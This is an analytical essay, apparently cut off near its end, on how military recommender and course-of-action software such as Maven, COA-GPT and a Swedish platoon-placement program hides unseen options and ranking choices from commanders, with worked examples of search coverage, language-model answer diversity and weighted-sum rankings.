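# Opacity in military recommender systems: unseen options, ranking methods and whether a recommended option is optimal

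## Military systems that recommend options

A military decision-support system is software that organises information or proposes options for a human who makes the decision. Armed forces have long used such software for narrow calculations, such as estimating the damage a bomb will do to nearby buildings. Newer systems generate or sift many possible plans, targets or pairings of weapons with targets, then show a ranked short list to a commander, who has the authority to choose. Opacity here means that the commander often can't see the rejected options or the calculation that ranked one option first. The best-known system with such a function is the US military's Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

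### Planning without the software

Planning has traditionally been the work of a staff, the group of officers who study a problem for the commander. The US Army teaches its staffs a sequence of steps called the military decision-making process, and other Western armies use similar ones.

The first substantive step in the sequence is mission analysis. Suppose a higher headquarters orders a brigade to secure a river crossing by Thursday morning. The staff identifies the tasks the order states and those it only implies, such as clearing the road to the river. It lists the troops, fuel and hours available, studies the ground and the enemy, and notes what the brigade may not do. The commander approves a restatement of the mission and tells the staff what sort of plan to look for.

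The staff then develops courses of action, usually two or three. A course of action is a possible plan for carrying out a mission, such as assaulting the bridge directly, fording the river upstream, or landing troops by helicopter on the far bank. Planners drop a draft if the brigade lacks the means for it, or if it would cause unacceptable losses, would not accomplish the mission, or is only a variant of another draft.

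The staff then wargames each plan. One officer plays the enemy, and the group talks through the plan move by move, including the enemy's likely reaction and the brigade's response. The staff may discover, for instance, that the bridging company will arrive two hours after the assault needs it. The staff then compares the plans, often in a table that scores each one on criteria such as speed, expected losses and simplicity, and recommends one. The commander can approve it, change it, merge it with another or tell the staff to start again.

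Human staffs also narrow the commander's choice. A commander short of time can order the staff to develop a single course of action, and a staff cannot present a plan that nobody thought of. Advocates of AI planning tools use this weakness to argue for them. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could reduce groupthink and favour-seeking among planners and find approaches they would have missed. Jensen's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study funded by the Pentagon's AI office, argues that small staffs working with agents produce better options faster than large traditional ones. With a human staff, though, the commander gave the guidance, knows the criteria and can ask an officer why nobody considered a particular option, such as crossing at a ford.

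Targeting follows its own cycle, which starts when the commander sets objectives. Analysts look for targets whose loss would serve those objectives and rank them by priority. Planners match weapons to targets, the commander approves the results and assigns forces, units carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the damage before the next round. For daily air operations, deliberate targeting runs on a 72-hour timeline, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes as decades old. When a target appears without warning, the same steps have to be completed in hours or minutes, which creates most of the pressure to automate.

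### Decision support and recommendation

Recommender systems were developed in online commerce, where they suggest products. In 2016, Gadepally, Hancock and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the Defense Department, described what these systems could do for military and intelligence users. Their paper, *Recommender Systems for the Department of Defense and Intelligence Community*, defines a recommender system as one that uses past user behaviour to suggest information suited to a user's goals.

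Their worked example has five analysts who rate six documents from 1 to 5. The first analyst has not yet read documents five and six, and the program must guess which she would value more. It compares her past ratings with those of her colleagues and keeps the two colleagues who resemble her most, with similarity scores of 0.85 and 0.71. It starts from her own average rating, which is 4. It then adjusts that figure by how far each of the two colleagues rated the document above or below their own averages, and the more similar colleague counts for more. For document five:

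4 + (0.85 × 0.83 + 0.71 × 0.67) / (0.85 + 0.71) ≈ 4.76

The same method gives about 2.76 for document six. The article prints 2.97, apparently by mistake, but the order is the same with either figure. The program therefore recommends document five.

The number predicts how one analyst would rate document five, based on people whose past ratings resemble hers. It does not measure whether the document is accurate or will help the mission. A shop can count sales, but a defence user wants to know whether an action makes mission success more likely, a measure Gadepally and colleagues called speculative. They added that errors have far more serious consequences in defence, and that government organisations update their software more slowly while the adversary keeps changing.

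Software that ignores past user behaviour is not a recommender system by their test, which would exclude a tool that ranks aircraft by distance and fuel, even if its output looks like a recommendation. A wider definition is more useful for military purposes: a recommender system is a decision-support system that selects and orders items or options from a larger pool for a user.

The wider definition covers several different jobs. One is filtering information, which means deciding which reports, images or alerts a person reads first. Gadepally and colleagues stress that filtering in their sense deletes nothing, so a persistent analyst can still find a low-ranked document. Another job is proposing plans or targets. A planning program has to construct its options, so nobody can look up a plan that it never constructed. A third is pairing resources with tasks, where the aircraft, shells and targets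 are already known and the program works out which should go with which. CSET examined a similar logistics problem, the resupply of ammunition to artillery units, and judged that decision support could make the work faster and less labour-intensive without loss of quality or human judgement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to survey military decision-support tools. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contains his report and the ICRC's observations on it. The tools range from software that recognises targets in sensor data to programs that model a weapon's effects or estimate civilian damage, and the ICRC also lists advice on whom to detain and for how long. Some outputs only describe a situation, such as classifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while others recommend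 an action. In the ICRC's example, a program reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and then names long-range artillery as the best course of action.

The ICRC also separates rule-based systems from learned ones. In a rule-based system, people write the criteria, and the same input always yields the same output. An engineer can trace the reason for an output, but the system works poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee. A learned system derives its criteria from training data. For example, it labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labeled "missile" in the data. The ICRC calls learned systems stochastic, meaning that they work on probabilities, and contrasts this with the fixed outputs of rules. However, a trained model with fixed settings can also return the same output every time. The more important difference is that no person wrote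 the learned system's criteria, so they are harder to inspect and the system's failures are harder to foresee.

Holland Michel is also concerned about consolidation, in which a complex system merges several analyses, each of which used to involve people, into one output. The user's only remaining task may then be to approve or reject a proposed plan.

### Maven in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. The project's main software platform, the Maven Smart System, puts drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieces together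 the system's functions from official demonstrations, press reporting and unpublished Palantir documents.

In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it and compares nearby aircraft or other strike assets on time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank the assets. This step, called pairing, is the most clearly documented recommending function in Maven.

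Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the function in grander terms in March 2026, saying that the military had gone from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" in one system. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece, describes the same demonstration, in which a detected target moves into a step named course-of-action generation, where the software helps to choose a weapon. "Course of action" here means how to strike one target, whereas the brigade staff at the river used the phrase for an entire operation. Palantir's documents also list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities, but CSIS does not explain how that part works.

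The figures for Maven's spread come largely from officials' speeches. A senior Pentagon official said on 22 September that the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by then, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. CSIS had earlier extrapolated roughly 80,000 users from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, and the official numbers broadly match that pace. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations, uses Maven for intelligence and operations data, and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, after previously limiting access to selected units, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available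 service-wide*.

In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the defence budget. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), which relies on Reuters' reading of the letter, gave the deadline as the end of September. About a week before then, Harper still described the change as an instruction, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The office that oversees Maven changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to a department notice that Newsroom America republished.

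Stanley credits Maven with helping the US military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any sacrifice of rigour or judgement, but its figures are not evidence of that. A count of strikes does not show how often the top-ranked asset was the right one, or how often anybody considered the next one down.

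Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform brought language models to Maven. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst facing an enemy tank asked the chatbot for three courses of action. CSIS treats that scenario as an illustration of planned features. More recently, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. His statement suggests that the feature has moved past the demonstration, but there is no public information on how commanders use it in operations.

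The choice of model for this work is also unsettled. Anthropic's Claude was the first, but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and requiring its own vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. In March a Marine colonel confirmed that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply technology for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, Maven would use. The choice matters to a commander because two models given the same facts may well propose different plans.

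In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a further layer, Agent Network. The Department of War (the Defense Department's current name), in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". Officials state there that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That assurance covers the final choice, but software will already have determined which findings become options. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the program said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

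Palantir's account describes the most automation. Its representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, in May 2026 that parts of the platform behind Maven can run almost by themselves, with the software completing the connection from sensor to weapon once a person approves a target. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, mentions trials in which a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. This is a company's description of what its product can do, and it does not establish that units in the field work this way. In public sources, software that drafts whole plans like a brigade's appears mainly as research. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes one testbed, COA-GPT, in which soldiers can draw on a shared map to convey their intent to AI agents.

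### What the list does not show

Suppose a commander sees a ranked list of three aircraft for a strike, with the distance, fuel and time to target for each. The commander can check those figures, but the list doesn't show what other options existed, how the aircraft were ranked or whether the top one is the best choice. The real Maven interface may show cleared users more than the public demonstrations do.

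The commander does not know which options the system left out. The option space is every option that a given description of the problem allows. The program generates some of these, called candidates, and the commander sees only those in the shown set. Any option outside the shown set is an unseen alternative. If the display lists three aircraft, a fourth might be missing because it cannot reach the target, because a database wrongly lists it as under repair, or because the display is limited to three, and the commander cannot tell which from the screen.

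The commander also cannot tell how the program ordered the list. Time to target might count for twice as much as fuel, or ten times as much, and a modest change in this weighting could put a different aircraft first. CSIS had access to Palantir's unpublished documents but gives no formula for Maven's ranking.

The "best" option might be the fastest, the cheapest, the least dangerous to the crew or the least dangerous to people near the target. In a system built on the Lincoln Laboratory model, it might only be the option that earlier users tended to choose in similar situations.

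## How a large option space becomes a short list

The size of an option space depends on how someone describes the problem. Suppose a battalion has ten platoons, small units of a few vehicles each, and a planning program divides the ground into seven areas. If any platoon can go to any area, there are 7^10 possible placements, or about 282 million. Dividing the same ground into 14 areas gives 14^10, or about 289 billion. If each platoon can also set off at one of three times, that number is multiplied by 3^10, or 59,049. If the description lets platoons stop anywhere and leave at any moment, there are infinitely many options.

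Whether a system can generate every option therefore depends on how the options are described. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, write that current AI can generate "all possible CoA options" once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. Their paper proposes a design for the South Korean military and reports no test of this claim. The claim could be true if the options are limited to a few listed routes and units combined in fixed ways, but it can't be true of a battalion's plans in general, because timing alone can vary without limit.

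### Five ways an option goes unseen

Suppose planning software shows three plans to the brigade commander at the river. A plan that the commander would have preferred can be missing for any of five reasons:

1. The system can't represent the plan. Its map treats the river as impassable except at two bridges, so no plan can include a ford.
2. The system could represent the plan but never generated it. Sending two thirds of the force over the southern bridge at night is a permitted combination, but the program ran out of time before trying it.
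3. A constraint removed the plan. A helicopter landing needs twelve working helicopters, and the maintenance database lists eleven.
4. The plan scored too low. A slow crossing upstream would cost fewer lives, but the formula rewards speed and puts the plan fortieth.
5. The plan scored well but the display left it out. It came fourth, and the screen has room for three.

Each omitted option has a different remedy. More computing time may uncover the night crossing, but the program can't find the ford until someone adds fords to the map. A phone call to the mechanics may restore the helicopter landing. The slow crossing will rise in the ranking if the commander tells the program to give more weight to lives, and the fourth plan will appear if the list is longer.

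Missing constraints also cause trouble, because an unworkable plan can then take a workable one's place on the list. This happened in DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in which AI tools matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for unsuitable weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and the general who described the errors blamed factors left out of the algorithms. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, one change to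 one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Most of that tool's bad recommendations therefore seem to have had a single cause, and generating more recommendations would not have fixed it.

### A program that places platoons

In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency describe their program in enough detail to follow it from its option space to its short list. The program recommends where a mechanised force should place its platoons to stop an enemy battalion advancing across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje. The map has 14 areas along the enemy's routes. The enemy has 13 platoons of infantry in armoured vehicles and three tank platoons. A candidate is one way of assigning the defending platoons to areas.

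The program starts with 256 placements, spread across the option space by a statistical design. It simulates and scores each one, then uses the 256 as a pool from which to make new placements.

In 40% of cases, the system makes a new placement by rank-based search. It draws a placement from the pool, with the best 256 times as likely to be drawn as the worst, and moves one randomly chosen platoon to a different area, favouring nearer areas. In the other 60%, it uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. The algorithm usually draws two placements from the pool, again favouring high ranks, and copies each platoon's area from one or the other at random. One time in twenty, it instead moves a single platoon to a random area. The system simulates each new placement, adds it to the pool and removes the worst of the 257. Schubert and colleagues chose the 40:60 split because it gave the best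 results in their trials with ten platoons.

In the simulation, the defending platoons drive to their areas at 30 km/h and wait. The enemy platoons follow routes recorded in a 2003 demonstration of intelligence software. When the two sides meet, the program looks up the losses in US Army planning tables, based on the ratio of forces and which side had time to prepare. A platoon that falls below 30% of its original strength counts as destroyed. If the defenders win a fight, the program tries various next moves for the survivors and follows the most successful.

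The program tries placements in batches of twelve and stops once 17 batches in a row, about 200 placements, have added nothing to the 40 best. The search has then stalled, but a better placement may still exist somewhere it didn't look. With ten platoons, the program evaluates about 4,500 placements, which takes seven or eight minutes on twelve processor cores.

The formula that scores the placements is:

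score = E_end + 0.2 × (F_start − F_end) − 0.1 × (E_start − E_end)

E is the enemy's combat value and F is the friendly force's, on a scale where a full armoured battalion counts as 1. The lowest score is best. E_end is the enemy strength that gets past the defence, and the two brackets are the friendly and enemy losses. The starting values are the same for every placement of a given force, so the program can drop them and rank placements by a shorter formula:

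1.1 × E_end − 0.2 × F_end

Schubert and colleagues give first priority to stopping breakthroughs and second priority to limiting friendly losses. Their formula doesn't always enforce that order, as two invented outcomes show. Placement A stops the enemy completely and leaves the defenders with a combat value of 0.20, so it scores −0.040. Placement B leaves the defenders with 0.50 but lets through an enemy force worth 0.05, a little less than one tank platoon, so it scores 0.055 − 0.100 = −0.045. B's lower score ranks it above A, although a commander with orders to let nobody past would choose A.

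The simulation also ignores terrain and weather, and its score has no term for civilians, time or ammunition. The enemy platoons keep to their routes however the battle goes, so plans are never tested against an enemy who sees the defence and turns away. With seven defending platoons, the best placement puts five of the six infantry platoons in area 12, where they win the final battle. Concentrating them there is much safer when the enemy is certain to arrive. If a defending platoon meets the enemy before reaching its destination, the program treats the move as illegal, discards the platoon and adds a severe penalty to the score, which in effect rules out a deliberate fight on the road.

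### Clustering the results

Schubert and colleagues decided against showing the commander just the best of thousands of scored placements, because the commander could then only accept or reject it, with little room to apply expertise. They warn that in the worst case, the commander might ignore the system altogether.

Showing the ten best scores would not solve the problem either, because many of the best placements are nearly the same. Ten entries might all put five platoons in area 12 and differ only in where they send the sixth. The program therefore groups similar placements into clusters and shows the best member of each. It measures the distance between two placements as:

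distance = 1 − (1 − d/n) × (1 − v/V)

Here d is the number of platoons that the two placements put in different areas, n is the total number of platoons, v is the gap between the two scores, and V is the gap between the best and worst scores. Identical placements have a distance of 0. If two placements of seven platoons differ in one platoon and their scores differ by a tenth of the full range, the distance is 1 − (6/7 × 0.9), or about 0.23. The program takes the placements one at a time, adding each to the best-fitting cluster if it is close enough to every member and otherwise starting a new cluster with it.

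The commander sees the ten best clusters, with similar ones placed close together. A large circle shows how many placements each cluster contains, and a coloured dot shows how good its best placement is. With seven platoons, the program found 51 clusters, but only two contained a placement that defeats the enemy. At least eight of the ten displayed clusters therefore contain no winning placement. The coloured dots make this clear to a commander who might otherwise assume that all ten are workable.

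Clustering can also mislead a commander who treats a cluster's averages as the plan. The display labels each cluster with the average number of platoons in each area. The top cluster for seven platoons contains 14 placements, each with one tank platoon. That platoon is most often in area 12, but the best placement, which the program recommends, puts it in area 14. Schubert and colleagues list the best placement separately, with a simulation of its battles that the commander can step through.

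### How much of the option space the program searched

With ten platoons, the program evaluates about 4,500 of the 289 billion possible starting placements, or roughly one in 64 million.

That count treats every platoon as different. Of the ten platoons in the test, eight are infantry and two are tanks, and the simulation gives all platoons of the same type the same starting point, speed and strength. Swapping two infantry platoons between areas therefore changes nothing in the model, and only the number of platoons of each type in each area matters. There are 203,490 ways to distribute eight identical infantry platoons over 14 areas and 105 ways to distribute two identical tank platoons. Multiplying these gives 21,366,450 placements, and 4,500 is about one in 4,750 of them.

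The program did the same work in both cases, but its coverage appears more than 13,000 times better when measured against the smaller count. That count suits the simulation, while the larger one would suit a real battalion in which one platoon is exhausted and another has trained on that road. Adding a fifteenth area would raise the smaller count to about 38.4 million and cut the coverage to one in 8,500, even though the program would have searched no less. Coverage therefore depends on which options someone has decided to count, and a coverage figure is meaningless without the total.

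Even if the total number of possible options were known, the share tried would be a poor measure of the quality of the options found. The search concentrates on placements near those that have already scored well, so 4,500 guided attempts should find better options than 4,500 random ones. The figure also excludes the moves the program tries after each battle.

Developers often report the number of options a system generates without giving a total to compare it with. According to the U.S. Air Force, two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far too many for a commander to read. The Air Force doesn't say how many of the 300 differed in ways that would matter to a commander.

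### Plans from templates and from language models

The Swedish program only determines who goes where. A full plan also needs tasks, an order of events and a purpose, which a program can produce by filling in a template or using a language model.

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) uses templates in COA-Bench, a small set of synthetic tests for planning software. Each plan is a form with slots for an objective, the assigned forces, a chain of actions and sometimes a branch, such as reconnaissance that determines whether to strike or withdraw. In each of 50 invented scenarios, a program filled in the form eight times for the enemy side. On average, 2.16 of the eight plans were non-dominated, meaning that no other plan was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A commander comparing plans on those criteria alone could therefore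 have discarded almost six of the eight on average.

Vidra and colleagues also found that one of their settings had no effect on the plans. It was supposed to change how the program framed a scenario, for example to favour one side, but the software only stored it as a label. They noticed because COA-Bench records the settings, plans and scores separately. In a less open system, a user could have changed the setting, seen the same plans and concluded that the plans were robust.

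Designers sometimes also narrow the option space on purpose. Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, wrote a special-purpose language for military actions to "vastly reduce the action space" that their learning program had to search. Without some such reduction, the search may be infeasible. But the program can't propose a plan that the language can't express, so the language's designer rules out some plans before the search begins.

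The same limit can apply to a language model, even though it can describe any plan that fits into words. COA-GPT, the US Army testbed mentioned earlier, is an example. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to plan the capture of an objective across a river with four bridges, in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The prompt listed the units on both sides and included extracts from Army doctrine that name six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack. The model produced a plan within seconds, and a person could then ask for changes.

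Every plan had to consist of commands that the game could carry out, and the prompt listed only two. A unit could move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or it could attack a particular enemy unit. Each of the 16 friendly units had to receive one command, which it then followed for the whole battle. The model could describe keeping a reserve until aircraft had destroyed the enemy's artillery, but it had no command for that. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this coarse control may explain why COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other AI methods they tested.

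The prompt also required plans to be "distinguishable", which copies the Army's rule against variants of the same plan. But the published request asks for only one course of action, so there is no other plan to distinguish it from. For the tests, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system but did not measure how much the five differed, though they attribute the variation in results to differences between plans. When a person gave two rounds of standard instructions, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, the average score rose and the scores varied less. Some narrowing of this sort is plainly good, because it comes from the commander's side and everyone can see it.

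Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, argues in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that a system like COA-GPT has a large advantage because it could generate dozens of plans, each with a different manoeuvre or level of risk, instead of a staff's usual two or three. The five-plan tests don't establish that. Gallitelli also objects that COA-GPT works in a closed world where the system has every unit's exact position and all losses count equally. Plans score higher for destroying enemy units and capturing bridges, so a plan that bypasses the enemy to avoid a fight may score poorly.

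Later systems add more components around the language model. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese research system that plans simulated air attacks on a defended target. One AI agent selects a few promising routes, and a second estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time for each. A third writes a detailed plan with timed actions for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker then looks for violations, such as a weapon fired beyond its range, and sends faulty plans back for repair. Finally, the system ranks the plans after running them against a simulated opponent that predicts the attackers' movements.

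A route that fails the first selection never gets a detailed plan, so nobody learns whether good timing or an escort would have made it workable. The repair step can also turn a bold plan into a cautious one, and the bold version then never appears on a list of rejected plans.

These steps seem to make plans more likely to succeed. In the simulator, the full system's plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13% for those from GLM-5 and 3% for those from Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The choice of language model therefore strongly affects which workable plans are available to rank.

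In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, also held in 2025, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, against 48% of the human planners', according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the planners' normal training, and the company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The officer in charge said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. The result is good evidence that software can apply stated constraints more reliably than people under stress, but it doesn't show that the tool's plans were varied, since a tool could reach 97% with many versions of one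 sound plan.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for the Brazilian armed forces, suggests comparing a system's recommendations with a list of courses of action drawn up by experts. This would come closer to measuring which options a generator misses. Recall, the share of the experts' plans that the system also found, would reveal some of them. Precision, the share of the system's plans that are on the experts' list, is more doubtful here because it would count a good new plan as a mistake.

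### Why asking again can return the same plan

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. Repeating the request draws from the same probabilities. If a model proposes an assault on the nearest bridge in 80% of its answers, five separate requests will all return the bridge assault about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the upstream ford has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, it takes 69 requests to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. The five bridge plans may have different names and phases, so someone reading the short list could mistake them for five different options.

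Researchers disagree about how severe the problem is. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with scores close to 1 for answers with similar meanings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

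Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and had another model label the 750 answers by content. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the rest contained a long tail of other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They also showed that 0.8 is a poor threshold, because between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed it simply by answering the same request. Even so, the pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected passed two to three times as often. The criticism weakens the claim that models have only one or two ideas. It does not undermine the 80% figure, and that concentration is the practical problem when a list has only three or five plans.

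Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares human answers with those from 23 models, tested in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 among answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 among people. By this measure, switching models closes about half the gap between repeated answers from one model and answers from a group of people.

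Increasing the randomness of a language model's sampling often fails to produce a wider range of good answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the probabilities that 14 models assign to possible next tokens. A few good continuations get most of the probability, and the other good ones are scattered among bad ones far down the ranking. More randomness therefore brings in nonsense along with the neglected alternatives. A strict cutoff removes the nonsense but also many good alternatives, and the losses multiply as the text gets longer. In the paper's simplest example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

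Other remedies work better. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for good answers that differ from one another. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different answers and the retrained one gave 40. Keeping a record of earlier answers also helps. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a model wrote exam questions in batches without access to its previous work, and 34% of the questions in batches 151 to 200 nearly duplicated questions from the first 50 batches. The proposed method stores accepted questions, rejects near-copies and steers each new request towards subjects not yet covered. A planning tool could similarly show the model its earlier plans and ask for one that crosses the river somewhere else.

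The wording of a request also affects how varied the options are. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analyses about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and concludes that models can write original poems but tend not to. When the requests were unusual, the poems were nearly as varied as those of human poets. A commander who asks for "three courses of action" may therefore get less variety than one who asks for a plan that avoids all the bridges, but the second commander must already suspect that such a plan is worth having.

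Most of this evidence comes from poems, metaphors and colours. Military plans may differ, since terrain and fuel rule out many ideas for people and models alike. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) used simulated international crises, which are closer to military planning. Agreement between the models' choices of action was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Adding the human participants lowered the figure only to 0.39. The models made some of the same choices but were far from unanimous, which again favours using several models over asking one repeatedly.

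A planning tool could also generate hundreds of written plans and cluster them, as the Swedish program does with placements. That program can easily measure how much two placements differ by counting the platoons that are in different areas, but written plans are harder to compare. If the tool merged every pair of texts with a similarity above 0.8, the results of Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it would also merge many plans with different ideas, and the plan to use the ford could be hidden in a cluster of bridge assaults.

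## How the remaining options are ranked

Most rankings of plans start from a weighted sum. The software scores each plan on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, and adds up the results. The Swedish formula of Schubert and colleagues combines enemy breakthroughs and losses on both sides in this way.

### Weighted sums

Suppose a commander has to evacuate 40 civilians from a town, and the software has found three workable plans. Plan A sends trucks down the main road, plan B sends armoured vehicles along a better protected route, and plan C uses helicopters. Each plan has scores for success, safety and speed, from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Success is the chance that everyone gets out, safety reflects the danger on the way, and speed reflects how soon the evacuation ends.

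| Plan | Success | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The next table ranks the same plans with three sets of weights, given in the order success, safety, speed.

| Weights | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.76 | 0.45 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.73 | 0.42 + 0.13 + 0.19 = 0.74 | A |
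| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.68 | 0.30 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.74 | 0.28 + 0.26 + 0.19 = 0.73 | B |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.70 | 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.70 | 0.28 + 0.13 + 0.38 = 0.79 | C |

Changing only the weights can put any of the three plans first. All three sets of weights are reasonable. A commander who expects an ambush might choose the second set, and one who expects an enemy attack by nightfall might choose the third. If safety and speed split the remaining weight equally, plan A comes first only when success has more than about 56% of the total weight.

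The effect of the weights depends on how the software turns facts into scores, so knowing the weights isn't enough. Suppose the speed score falls from 1 for an instant evacuation to 0 for one that takes ten hours. The speed scores of A and B then correspond to four hours, and C's to half an hour. If the designer stretches the scale to 20 hours, the speed scores of A and B rise to 0.80 and C's rises to 0.975. With the first set of weights, C then drops from second place to last. The longer scale halves the influence of speed, but the screen would still show speed's weight as 0.2.

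A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A commander who would never accept a safety score below 0.6 needs a constraint that excludes every plan below that score, including plan A, because no moderate weight on safety guarantees the same result.

Designers differ on how much of the ranking the user controls. C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights* (2021) describes a US Army tool that lets soldiers set their objectives and priorities before it suggests the best action. Park and colleagues' South Korean proposal would compare plans on probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, then recommend the optimal one. Someone would still have to decide how much extra damage to accept for a slightly better chance of success.

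### Plans that no weights put first

Software can do part of the ranking without any weights. Suppose the evacuation has a fourth plan, D, which is to march out on foot at night. It scores 0.70 for success, 0.80 for safety and 0.10 for speed. Plan B is just as safe as D and better on the other two criteria, so B dominates D, and D can't beat B under any weights. No plan dominates A, B or C, and these three non-dominated plans form the Pareto front. Dropping D is harmless if the three criteria cover everything that matters, but if the commander also cares about leaving unnoticed, D may be the best of the four.

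It would be natural to assume that every non-dominated plan comes first under some set of weights, but this is false. Take three plans scored only on success and safety: P scores (1, 0), Q scores (0, 1) and R scores (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another. If success has weight w, safety has weight 1 − w, and the weighted sums are:

- P: w
- Q: 1 − w
- R: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so either P or Q always scores higher than R. On a graph of the two scores, R lies below the straight line from P to Q, and a weighted sum never ranks such a point first.

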